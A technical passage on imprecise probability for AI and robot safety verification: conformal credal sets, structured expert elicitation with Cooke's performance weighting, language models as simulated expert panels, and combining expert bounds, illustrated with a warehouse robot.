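Another approach builds a credal set from an ordinary log, without any known distributions. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions Are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, build on work by Leonardo Cella and Ryan Martin that reads each p-value as an upper probability. The upper probability of an event is the largest p-value of any outcome in it, and the lower probability is one minus the upper probability that the event does not happen. The credal set contains every distribution that respects these bounds. The p-values from the robot's log give:

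| Event | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0% | 0.995% |
| Stall | 0% | 5.5% |
| Collision or stall | 0% | 5.5% |
| Completion | 94.5% | 100% |

Caprio and colleagues prove that this credal set and the ordinary conformal set carry the same information about the next outcome. For any error rate δ, the conformal set is the smallest set of outcomes to which every distribution in the credal set gives a probability of at least 1 − δ. Their proof covers full conformal prediction, which adds each candidate outcome to the data before computing the scores. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2026) extends it to split conformal prediction when there are finitely many possible outcomes.

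The set does not always contain the true distribution. Caprio and colleagues conclude from a result of Martin's that it does, although they note that his work does not show this explicitly. But if a robot with a true collision rate of 2% logs one collision in 200 moves, every distribution in the set has a collision rate of at most 2/201, or about 0.995%, so the set excludes the true distribution. The IDM gives the same upper bound at s = 1, also without a coverage guarantee. The construction therefore expresses outcome coverage as a credal set but does not guarantee that the set contains the true distribution.

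The set is also hard to interpret as an estimate, because the true distribution is not at its centre. The most plausible outcome has an upper probability of 100%, so the set always contains a distribution in which that outcome is certain. In an example by Caprio and colleagues, three outcomes occurred 20, 30 and 50 times. The second outcome has a lower probability of zero and an upper probability of 51/101, far above its observed frequency of 30%.

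More data does not fully solve this problem. Chau and colleagues show that the set never shrinks to a single distribution with a finite number of calibration scores, and may not do so even in the limit if the outcomes are random. With an unlimited log, the robot's upper collision probability would approach the true rate, but the lower one would stay at zero. This does not affect the check against a collision limit, because the verifier uses only the upper probability.

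A more serious problem arises when no outcome fits the data well, as might happen when the robot meets an unfamiliar forklift. If every p-value is below 100%, no distribution can satisfy the bounds, because the probabilities have to sum to one. The usual fix is to raise the largest p-value to 100%, but Chau and colleagues point out that this removes the warning an empty conformal set would have given. They suggest reporting the original maximum separately.

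### An envelope of predictive distributions

*CREDO* (Cabezas, Sloman and colleagues, 2026) works in the reverse order, starting with a credal set and then calibrating it. The method is for regression, where the outcome is a number such as a braking distance. It fits a Bayesian model, whose posterior gives many plausible predictive distributions for each input. Each distribution has a central interval that contains, say, 90% of its probability. The method discards the most extreme endpoints of these intervals and forms an envelope from the lowest remaining endpoint to the highest.

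Split conformal prediction then corrects the envelope. The score is how far an observed value falls outside the envelope, and it is negative for a value inside. If the envelope for a stop runs from 76 to 84 cm and the cutoff is 1.5 cm, the final interval runs from 74.5 to 85.5 cm. A negative cutoff would narrow the envelope.

The guarantee covers only the next measured value, on average over inputs. The credal set could exclude the true distribution at every input and the theorem would still hold, because the conformal correction would make up for the error. Cabezas and colleagues prove that every distribution in the credal set gives the envelope at least its nominal probability, but this helps a verifier only if the set contains the true distribution. A verifier can therefore use the interval to bound the next braking distance but still has no admissible set of distributions with a known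 error rate.

The method is more useful for showing where data are scarce. An adaptive version measures how far an input is from its nearest neighbours in the training data and discards fewer endpoints when that distance is large. Both versions reached the target coverage of 90% on 12 standard datasets, with 30 runs on each. On a house-price dataset, their intervals for unusual inputs were 1.64 times as long as those for ordinary ones, compared with 1.36 times for standard conformal quantile regression. On an electricity dataset, however, the intervals for unusual inputs were slightly shorter.

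### Covering a larger model's predictions

When true distributions are impractical to obtain, a better model's predictions can substitute for them. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (Huang, 2026) considers a small model that has to run on cheap hardware, with a large, more reliable model available during calibration. The builder runs both models on a set of inputs and measures the distance between their predicted distributions on each one. A corrected quantile of these distances becomes the radius of a ball around the small model's prediction, and the ball contains the large model's distribution with high probability. The method appeared earlier in *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference* (2025).

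Calibration needs no labels, since the large model provides the distributions. For the robot, a fast onboard simulator could replace the small model, and a detailed simulator at the factory could replace the large one. The manufacturer could then easily generate thousands of calibration sites and reach an error rate of 0.1%.

This guarantee covers the detailed simulator's distribution, not the true one, because the calibration uses no observed outcomes. If the simulator gives a collision rate of 0.1% for a warehouse where the true rate is 2%, the set will probably contain the 0.1% distribution, as the theorem guarantees, but may well exclude the true one. Mistakes that the two simulators share don't widen the set.

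The method can still be one step in an argument about the real robot. If the detailed simulator is within r₁ of the truth with error rate δ₁, and the fast one is within r₂ of the detailed one with error rate δ₂, then a ball of radius r₁ + r₂ around the fast prediction contains the truth with error rate at most δ₁ + δ₂. This works for total variation but not for some other measures of difference, such as relative entropy. The manufacturer also needs real sites to establish r₁, so the original shortage of known distributions remains.

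### Averages over calibration data and over inputs

The coverage of a conformal set is marginal, meaning it is averaged over both the calibration data and the inputs the system receives. Either average can hide failures, and Chau and colleagues stress that the coverage does not generally hold for a particular input.

With the 20 braking scores, a cutoff at the 19th score covers 90.5% of future stops on average over repeated calibrations, but coverage falls below 90% in about 39% of calibrations and below 80% in about 7%. The operator can instead require coverage to reach the target with high probability over the calibration data. If the cutoff is the largest of 29 scores, the operator can be 95% confident that the interval covers at least 90% of future stops.

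Huang shows how much this can matter for tail risk, here the average loss over the worst tenth of cases. The task was to mark polyps in medical images, and the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels left unmarked. The tail risk had to stay below 0.2 in at least 80% of calibrations. A method that controls the tail risk only on average met the limit in 65% of 1,000 trials. Huang's method, which bounds the risk with a betting test like the one for collision rates, met it in 83%.

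Controlling the worst tenth also protects against a loss concentrated in a few inputs, but only when the loss can vary in size. If the loss only measures whether a set misses, a 1% miss rate overall is a 10% miss rate in the worst tenth of cases, so controlling the worst tenth amounts to choosing a smaller δ.

The average over inputs is harder to deal with. If a tenth of the robot's stops are on wet floors, an interval with 90% coverage could be right on every dry stop and wrong on every wet one. Similarly, in the calibration with 20 warehouses, the 10% of sites that the set of distributions misses could be those with the most collisions, where a simulator tuned on ordinary sites is likely to be least accurate. The bound on total harm would still hold for a site chosen at random, but it might not hold for a warehouse known to have wet floors.

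The simplest remedy is to calibrate separately in each group that matters. Wet stops then have their own scores and cutoff, so the guarantee holds among wet stops. At δ = 1%, each group needs at least 99 scores. The builder also has to know which groups are dangerous. A more flexible method by Gibbs and colleagues gives guarantees over a chosen class of groups or shifts in the inputs. Caprio and colleagues mention this method but have not yet extended their credal sets to it.

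Cabezas and colleagues prove that CREDO's coverage approaches the target at almost every individual input as the data grow. The proof requires the Bayesian model to be correctly specified, the kind of assumption conformal prediction is supposed to avoid. Chau and colleagues also prove that, for common regression scores, the distributions a conformal credal set allows for the p-value are the same at every input. An operator who ranks inputs by a summary of those distributions would therefore get no warning about dangerous inputs.

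### When the agent chooses the inputs

An agent that acts on the set's predictions breaks exchangeability, because its choices determine which inputs come next. Suppose a robot can take ten routes, each with a 90% conformal upper bound on its collision probability. If the bounds fail independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one is too low. A robot that always takes the route with the lowest bound tends to pick one whose bound is too low, so the bounds on the routes it takes can hold far less than 90% of the time.

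If the list of routes is fixed in advance, the builder can divide δ among them, as with the transition intervals. Each bound then has an error rate of 1% and needs at least 99 calibration scores instead of 9.

More often, the agent changes how frequently each situation occurs. If the new distribution of situations is within a total variation distance v of the old one, coverage falls by at most v. For example, if the target is 90% and v is 0.05, coverage is still at least 85%. Barber and colleagues generalise this idea by giving more weight to calibration points that resemble the new case. Caprio and colleagues also name this work as a future extension. The builder still needs a bound on the shift, which the calibration data do not provide.

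If the builder knows exactly how the frequencies have changed, weighting can restore full coverage. Suppose 2 of the 20 calibration stops were on wet floors, matching a long-run share of 10%, and a new policy raises that share to 50%. Each wet stop then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each dry stop a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, so the 20 stops have a total weight of 20. A new wet stop adds 5, which is 20% of the new total. Because this exceeds the 10% error rate, the weighted set has to include every braking distance. The set is therefore uninformative in the situation that the agent has made more common, until the operator has logged more wet stops. Fannjiang and colleagues adapted such weights to protein design, where an algorithm uses past results to choose which proteins to test next. Their method also requires knowing how the choice depends on the data.

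Another remedy is to treat a whole run of the system as one data point. Dietterich and Hostetler, whose work Javanmardi and colleagues cite, build conformal intervals for the future path of an agent that follows a fixed policy in a Markov decision process. The moves within a run may depend on one another in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. But the intervals cover the path the agent will take, not the probabilities that generate it. A shift of 200 moves also gives only one calibration score, so an error rate of 1% requires at least 99 shifts. If the operator changes the policy, calibration has to start again with new shifts.

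## Eliciting probabilities from experts and scoring their accuracy

Sometimes there are no data to count or calibrate on. The harm may be too rare to appear in any log, or the warehouse robot may be about to work beside people for the first time. An operator planning a new policy may need a bound on how much the policy will change the robot's inputs, and past inputs can't provide one. The builder then has to ask people who understand the system. Expert elicitation is a family of procedures for getting their judgements as probabilities and, where possible, checking how accurate those probabilities are.

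The check is necessary because most experts are overconfident and give ranges that are too narrow. An admissible set built from such ranges would exclude the true model more often than its error rate δ allows.

### Asking about something observable

In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) advise describing to experts an experiment that would settle the question but is impractical to run. For example, nobody could check an answer to "How dangerous is the robot around people?", so the experts might instead be asked, "In its first 10,000 moves within two metres of a worker, how many times will the robot touch someone?"

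The wording must also specify any conditions on the quantity being estimated. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran panels of simulated experts, language models told to answer as particular specialists. For a question about the cost of ransomware, the briefing put the share of victims who pay at 30% and the average payment at $550,000. The question was about the amount paid when a victim pays, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks (30% of $550,000). After Lorenz and Fritz made the condition explicit, one panel's median came within 6% of the human experts' median at every level of AI capability.

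After writing the questions, the builder recruits a panel of experts. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, report that groups of 5 to 12 usually judge better than individuals and that larger groups add little. Age, experience and standing among peers rarely predict who will judge best, so it makes sense to recruit people with different knowledge, such as a robotics engineer and a shift supervisor who has watched workers take shortcuts.

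The builder also writes seed questions, whose answers the builder knows or will soon learn but the experts don't know. In one elicitation on food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200, while the experts' middle estimates averaged 533. For the robot, a seed question might be how many of 5,000 moves at another site ended in a stall.

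Hemming and colleagues recommend seed questions that draw on the same knowledge as the target questions and have the same format. The seed questions should be neither easy to guess nor impossible to reason about, and should concern future measurements when they can. At least two people who know the field should review them. Cooke and colleagues add that the experiment that would answer a target question, but is impractical to run, often suggests a similar measurement that someone has already made but not published.

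For each question, the expert usually states three quantiles. An engineer who gives 2, 10 and 40 contacts per 10,000 moves believes there is a 5% chance that the true number is at most 2, a 50% chance that it is at most 10 and a 95% chance that it is at most 40. Her 90% range is 2 to 40. For rare harms, an expert may reasonably give zero for both the 5% and the 50% quantile, but Cooke's scoring method requires them to differ. Hemming and colleagues separated the two quantiles in such answers by replacing the zeros with tiny positive numbers.

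Finally, someone has to record the questions, the briefing, every expert's answers and reasons, and the rule for combining the answers. Nobody else can repeat an elicitation without the briefing and the individual estimates, and Lorenz and Fritz found few published elicitations that included both.

### How the main protocols differ

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates and arguments, and the experts revise their answers over further rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for senior or forceful members to sway the others. A study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. Several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years for a risk assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990.

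The IDEA protocol, named for its steps "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", has two rounds of private estimates with an open discussion between them. Experts often give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and their confidence that the range contains the truth. In earlier tests, this format reduced overconfidence compared with asking for fixed quantiles. The analyst then rescales each range to a common confidence level. If an engineer is 60% confident that the number of contacts lies between 5 and 20, with a best estimate of 10, stretching each side by 90/60 gives a 90% range of 2.5 to 25. This assumes that the width of her range grows in proportion to her confidence, which she may not believe.

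In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts first make private judgements. A facilitator then helps the group agree on one distribution that a rational, impartial observer of their discussion might hold. Roger Cooke's classical model doesn't require agreement. Analysts usually interview the experts one at a time and weight each expert's answers by that expert's performance on seed questions.

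| Step | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF | Classical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts state | Varies by study | Lowest, highest and best estimates, with confidence | A private distribution, then a shared one | Usually 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles |
| Experts interact | Through anonymous summaries | In open discussion between private estimates | In open discussion until they agree | Usually not at all |
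| Seed questions | Optional | Optional | Not used for weighting | Required |
| Final answer | Summary of the last round | Usually an equal-weight average | The agreed distribution | Average weighted by performance |

A builder can combine steps from the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model. Hemming and colleagues applied Cooke's scoring to an IDEA study in which 58 participants, in eight groups, predicted 13 future measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. Discussion and feedback had improved the participants' final answers. In one version of the classical model, experts also meet and discuss before answering separately. Cooke and colleagues consider this version faster but less engaging for each expert.

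### Cooke's scores for accuracy and information

Cooke's method treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis. An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four ranges. If her probabilities are right, the true answers fall into these ranges with probabilities p = (5%, 45%, 45%, 5%). Let N be the number of seed questions and s_i the share of true answers that fell into range i. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix to the paper by Cooke and colleagues, compares the two with the statistic

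R = 2N · Σ s_i · ln(s_i / p_i).

If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, R approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Her statistical accuracy is the probability of getting an R at least as large as hers by chance. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and a score near zero means her probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

Suppose two engineers each answer 20 seed questions.

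| | At or below the 5% quantile | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Anna | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 3 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

For Anna,

R = 2 · (6·ln 6 + 5·ln(5/9) + 4·ln(4/9) + 5·ln 5) ≈ 25.2,

which gives a statistical accuracy of about 0.000014. Her 90% ranges held the truth only 9 times in 20. Ben's ranges held it 15 times, which is still fewer than the expected 18, but his R is only 4.0 and his accuracy is 0.27. The chi-square approximation is rough when two of the expected counts are 1, but the gap between the engineers is far too large for this to matter.

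Because R is proportional to N, the same overconfidence lowers an expert's accuracy more when there are more questions. To compare Anna with an expert who answered ten questions, the analyst keeps her shares but sets N to 10, which raises her accuracy to 0.0055.

An expert could achieve good accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also scores information, which measures how concentrated her distributions are. For each question, the analyst takes an interval that covers every expert's quantiles and the true answer, with a margin of usually 10% on each side. If r_i is the share of this interval that lies in the expert's range i, her information on the question is

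Σ p_i · ln(p_i / r_i).

This formula uses a uniform distribution as the background. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, analysts use a logarithmic scale instead. On an interval from 0 to 100 contacts, quantiles of 10, 30 and 60 score 0.41. Quantiles of 20, 30 and 45, which have a 90% range half as wide, score 0.98.

The expert's weight, before the analyst rescales all the weights to sum to one, is

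w = accuracy × average information, if accuracy is at least α, and 0 otherwise.

The analyst chooses the cut-off α that gives the weighted combination the highest product of accuracy and information on the seed questions. If Anna's average information is 0.98 and Ben's is 0.41, Ben still gets about 8,000 times her weight without a cut-off. Accuracy largely determines the weights because it often varies by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information varies much less.

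The cut-off also means that, in the long run, an expert maximises her expected score only by stating her real beliefs. Scoring a whole set of answers together can reveal errors that adding up separate scores would miss. Suppose an expert gives heads a probability of one half on every toss of a coin. If the analyst scored each toss separately and added the results, the expert would get the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads would be strong evidence against her stated probability.

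Cooke's accuracy score treats errors in both directions alike, which is a drawback when setting a safety limit. If the true answers fall 1, 4, 5 and 10 times into one expert's four ranges, and 10, 5, 4 and 1 times into another's, both experts get the same accuracy score. If the questions concern accident rates, the first expert badly underestimated half of them, while the second was too pessimistic. A builder who plans to use the 95% quantiles as upper bounds should therefore also report how often the truth exceeded them. The truth exceeded Anna's 5 times in 20. If her upper quantiles were right, the probability of at least 5 such cases would be about 0.3%.

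### Overconfidence and the value of weighting

Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 seed questions from their own fields. Only 140 of the experts, about a quarter, had a statistical accuracy above 5%. In the reef study, 23 of the 58 participants exceeded that level.

This test is easy to pass. With ten seed questions, an expert whose 90% ranges miss the true value four times, twice on each side, has an accuracy of 0.10 and passes, even though the ranges contained the true value only 60% of the time. An expert can also fail without being overconfident. Hemming and colleagues describe an expert whose 50% quantile is exactly right on nine of ten questions. Cooke's rules place all nine answers in the second range, so the expert fails.

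Most panels still include one or two experts who pass, and weighting is meant to find them. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts. They scored each combination by the product of its accuracy and information. When they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them, performance weights scored higher in 32 of the 33 studies.

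Such a test favours performance weights, so they also set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested both combinations on the rest, averaging over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 0.1%. With the enlarged collection, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies.

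The gain from performance weights comes from narrower distributions. On questions not used to set the weights, performance weights had an average accuracy of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights and 0.5 for an ideal expert. In the 33 earlier studies, performance weights had about twice the information of equal weights. A builder who needs the set to contain the truth may reasonably prefer equal weights, since Cooke's combined score can improve even when accuracy falls. But the evidence for lower accuracy is weak in any one study, because ten seed questions leave only two for testing after the split.

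Cooke and colleagues therefore tested whether some experts are consistently better than others. They shuffled the answers to each seed question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study, so that each artificial expert had a random mixture of the panel's answers. If the differences between experts were due to luck, the original panel's average accuracy should exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Their results also suggest that in about a fifth of panels the differences may be due to luck, and weighting the experts would help little there.

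Other researchers have found less benefit from performance weights. Colson and Cooke review an early test by Robert Clemen, who removed one seed question at a time and predicted its answer using performance weights based on the others. These weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

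Cooke objects that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose a coin lands equally often on each side, and one expert gives heads a probability of 80% while another gives it 20%. The experts get equal weight if they are scored on all the tosses. Removing one tail makes the first expert's record look four times as good as the second's, so the combined forecast for that toss gives tails only 32%. The objection is sound, but it doesn't show how much performance weights would help in an unbiased test.

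Even in Colson and Cooke's data, performance weights can do well on the seed questions used to set them and poorly on others. In a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, performance weights scored 0.61 and equal weights 0.36 on the questions used for weighting. On held-back questions, performance weights scored less than half as well as equal weights. Having a highly accurate best expert predicted where weighting would help, but the number of experts and the number of seed questions did not. Hemming and colleagues conclude that performance weights can improve on equal weights, but that this can't be guaranteed in advance. The builder can compute both and see which does better on held-back seed questions.

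### Two elicitations about AI risk

Experts are now estimating AI risks for which there is little historical data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model combines the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the probability of success and the damage per successful attack. The baseline figures describe a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI, and the experts estimate how each figure changes as AI improves.

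The researchers represented AI capability by the hardest task a system can complete on either Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. This makes the questions more definite, because an expert can examine a task and consider what a system that can complete it could also do. Experts must still judge how completing these tasks relates to carrying out real attacks, especially for steps such as deceiving employees, which neither benchmark measures.

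The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part, and asked them about one of the nine models, which covers a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized businesses. Estimating all ten factors at five capability levels would take 50 estimates per round, so the researchers skipped factors that already had a baseline probability of at least 85%. The experts answered in two rounds with an online discussion between them, following the IDEA protocol. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper, explains that the four-part question format is used to reduce overconfidence.

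For each step of an attack, the experts gave the probability that it would succeed if the previous step had succeeded. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the probability that the whole attack succeeds, without assuming that the steps are independent. For example, if half of attackers get into a network and 80% of those lock its files, 40% of all attackers do both.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, so the estimates were least certain for the most capable AI systems. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published the numbers mainly so that other experts can identify where they disagree.

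Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed a far larger panel of 272 experts in three Delphi rounds in late 2025. The experts assessed 24 AI risks for the following five years, dividing their probability among levels of harm from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to institutions. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments carried on as usual. With pragmatic safeguards, five risks remained above 10% and all 24 remained above 5%.

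The highest figure was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The interval is for the panel's average opinion, so surveying thousands more experts would narrow it even if they all shared the same mistake. Saeri and colleagues stress that the figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

Experts may also interpret the definition of a catastrophe differently. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so an expert who thinks of financial losses may consider the threshold met much sooner than one who thinks of deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria may not be equivalent. Some of the 24 risks also overlap, so their probabilities should not be added together. The survey is useful for deciding which risks to study first, but a verifier would need a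 more precise definition of each harm before using the survey's probabilities as bounds.

### Language models in place of experts

Human panels are too slow and expensive for models with thousands of parameters, so Murray and colleagues also obtained estimates from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude answered as five different security specialists, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values. The simulated experts' probabilities closely matched the human panel's, but their estimates of quantities were often lower. The simulated experts also expressed less uncertainty, especially about more capable AI.

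Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They took published success rates of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and asked a panel to estimate it from the others. Each panel consisted of one language model in five roles. The two main models were GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded. Their estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98, with an average error of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Averaging the other results gave an average error of 12.3 to 20.0 points.

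The panels' estimates depended on the evidence they received. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the average correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22. The simulated experts' ranges of plausible values contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz had not asked for ranges at a fixed confidence level, and they warn against treating them as confidence intervals. A builder who used the ranges as bounds would often exclude the true value, even though the central estimates are good.

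They also repeated three studies of human experts. In one, two human panels estimated how much AI would help people develop malware, and their average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of the human panels by only 5.0 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's panel differed by 12.8 points. Agreement was weaker for open-ended quantities and distant forecasts, where human experts are also least certain.

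Agreement among simulated experts is weak evidence, because copies of one model share its errors. Suppose the shared error is typically 5 percentage points, and each simulated expert adds an independent error of typically 2 points. Averaging five simulated experts reduces the typical error from 5.4 points to 5.1, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to 5.0. If five human experts had independent errors of typically 5.4 points, averaging their estimates would reduce the typical error to 2.4 points. Real experts read the same papers, so their errors aren't fully independent, but Cooke and colleagues cite research on older studies in which very few experts had strongly correlated errors.

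Lorenz and Fritz found that the roles add little variety. In the first round, different roles on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same role on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of each other's answers, the difference between roles fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. A Delphi round can make a panel of copies of one model look almost unanimous without adding any evidence. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the disagreement between models.

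Using several models is better than using one, but they can share errors. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a study of melting ice sheets, both main models gave a median sea-level rise of about 65 mm by 2050 under strong warming, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. Nobody yet knows which estimate is closer to the truth, and the agreement between the two models isn't enough to tell.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop whose participants considered domain experts, professional forecasters and simulated experts as sources of estimates. The report recommends putting simulated experts through a structured process similar to the one for humans. This process could include far more seed questions than the one for humans, since a language model can easily answer a thousand of them. But the answers must not have been in the model's training data, so the builder needs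 questions about events after the training cut-off and a fresh set for each new model.

### From seed questions to unprecedented events

Even for human experts, seed questions provide limited evidence about the errors that matter most. The 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues collected each used between 7 and 21 seed questions. If an engineer answers 20 and the true value never exceeds her 95% quantile, we can say with 95% confidence only that true values exceed her 95% quantiles less than about 14% of the time. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 questions with no failures. A normal panel study can therefore reveal that an expert is badly overconfident, but it can't establish the small error rates that a safety case may require.

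This calculation also assumes that the target question is like the seed questions, in the same sense that conformal prediction requires exchangeable data. An engineer might estimate stalls in existing warehouses well but have no idea how workers will behave around a robot they have never seen. Cooke and colleagues concede that their results might not extend to the target questions if differences between experts depend on the particular seed questions. This is hard to check because the true answers to target questions rarely become known.

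In a small test on the benchmark CyberGym, the simulated panels made their largest error on AI agents that had outperformed every agent in the evidence. The panels were accurate when they could interpolate between known results, but less accurate when they had to extrapolate.

A builder can make seed questions more relevant by taking them from earlier changes of the same kind. For the robot, the questions could cover the first month after other machines began working beside people, and the experts would see only what was known beforehand. The builder should score these answers separately from those about routine operation. An expert who does well on them has at least predicted well in the face of surprises, although the next surprise may be of a different kind.

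## Turning expert answers into a set and updating it with data

An expert who gives three quantiles describes only part of a distribution. The engineer who answered 2, 10 and 40 contacts per 10,000 moves assigned 5% probability to at most 2 contacts, 45% to 3–10, 45% to 11–40 and 5% to more than 40. She didn't say how the probability spreads within each range. A builder can admit every distribution that matches her three quantiles, and these distributions form a credal set. If an analyst filled the gaps with a smooth curve, its shape would be the analyst's own assumption.

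### What the quantiles leave open

The expected number of contacts in this set is largest when all the probability in each range is at its upper end. The first three ranges end at 2, 10 and 40, and the last could extend to 10,000, which is one contact for every move. This gives an expected number of about 523. Putting the probability at the lower ends gives about 8. The average probability of a contact per move therefore lies between 0.08% and 5.2%.

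Almost all of the upper figure comes from the last 5% of probability, and the engineer said only that this part lies above 40. Fitting a smooth curve to her answers would have added an assumption about the tail without anyone noticing. If she can also justify a maximum of 200 contacts, the largest expected number falls to about 33, or 0.33% per move. A builder should therefore ask for a maximum and the reasons for it.

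Some experts find ranges easier to give than quantiles. Suppose an expert is at least 50% sure that the number of contacts is between 5 and 20, and at least 90% sure that it is between 2 and 40. Every distribution that fits these answers can be built by placing 50% of the probability anywhere in the inner range, 40% anywhere in the outer range and the last 10% anywhere. Chau and colleagues prove this result for conformal credal sets, and it also holds here. The upper probability of more than 20 contacts is then 50%, and that of more than 40 is 10%.

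### Checking and tightening stated bounds

Experts can also state bounds on the probabilities directly. Suppose an engineer says that the robot completes 95% to 96.5% of its moves, stalls in 6% to 10% and collides in 0.2% to 2%. Walley proposed two checks for such statements.

The first is avoiding sure loss. Walley read a lower probability as the highest price a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens. This engineer would pay 95 cents for a ticket on completion, 6 cents for one on a stall and 0.2 cents for one on a collision. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so she would spend 101.2 cents to receive 100 whatever the robot does, and no probability distribution satisfies her bounds.

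The check shows that her three lower bounds can't all be right, but not which one is wrong. She might reduce the one on completion or the one on stalls, so the analyst should ask her instead of adjusting the numbers. Suppose she reduces her lower bound on stalls to 3%. The lower bounds now add up to 98.2% and the upper bounds to 108.5%, so at least one distribution fits.

The second check, natural extension, derives the bounds that the stated bounds jointly imply. If the robot completes at least 95% of its moves and collides in at least 0.2%, it can stall in at most 4.8%, so the stated maximum of 10% was too loose.

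| Outcome | First statement | After the first check | After natural extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 95–96.5% | 95–96.5% | 95–96.5% |
| Stall | 6–10% | 3–10% | 3–4.8% |
| Collision | 0.2–2% | 0.2–2% | 0.2–2% |

Natural extension also bounds the probabilities of events the engineer never mentioned. The probability that a move ends in either a stall or a collision must lie between 3.5% and 5%, because completion is the only other outcome. Adding the separate bounds for stalls and collisions would give a wider range, 3.2% to 6.8%.

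With many outcomes, a computer can do both checks by linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity subject to linear constraints. If no distribution satisfies the constraints, the bounds incur a sure loss. Otherwise, the program finds the tightest bounds on any event. The constraints can also include comparisons between probabilities, which experts often find easier to give than numbers. If the engineer adds that stalls are at least five times as common as collisions, the upper probability of a collision falls from 2% to 0.83%, because the combined probability of collisions and stalls can't exceed 5%.

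Bickis's *The Geometry of Imprecise Inference* describes a theorem of Walley's that if the bounds are coherent, there is a set of ordinary distributions whose smallest and largest expectations are exactly those bounds. The builder can therefore give the verifier either the bounds or the set, and the verifier will reach the same answer.

### Joining several experts

Suppose the two engineers from the seed-question example, Anna and Ben, estimate the robot's collision rate. Anna says 0.2% to 0.8%, with a best estimate of 0.4%. Ben says 0.6% to 2%, with a best estimate of 1.2%.

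| Method | Collision rate | When it is sure to contain the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average of best estimates | 0.8% | Never |
| Average of the bounds | 0.4–1.4% | If both are right |
| Convex hull | 0.2–2% | If at least one is right |
| Intersection | 0.6–0.8% | If both are right |

The weighted average is a single number, and it would be the same if both engineers had said 0.8%. Averaging their full distributions would preserve some of the spread in their beliefs, but the result would still be a single distribution, with one collision probability for the next move. Cooke's performance weights would move that probability close to Ben's 1.2%, since Ben's weight is thousands of times Anna's, and the robot would then fail a 1% limit that it passes with equal weights.

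The convex hull contains everything either engineer accepts, plus all mixtures, so the most extreme expert determines its width. If a shift supervisor gives a range of 5% to 10%, the hull grows to 0.2% to 10%. The intersection becomes empty, because no collision rate falls within all three experts' ranges.

Anna's 90% ranges missed the truth on 11 of the 20 seed questions and Ben's on 5. If these shares were their actual error rates, the intersection could miss the true rate with a probability of up to 80%, the sum of 55% and 25%. The hull misses only if both engineers are wrong, so its error rate is at most Ben's 25%. If their mistakes were independent, the error rate would be 66% for the intersection and at most 14% for the hull.

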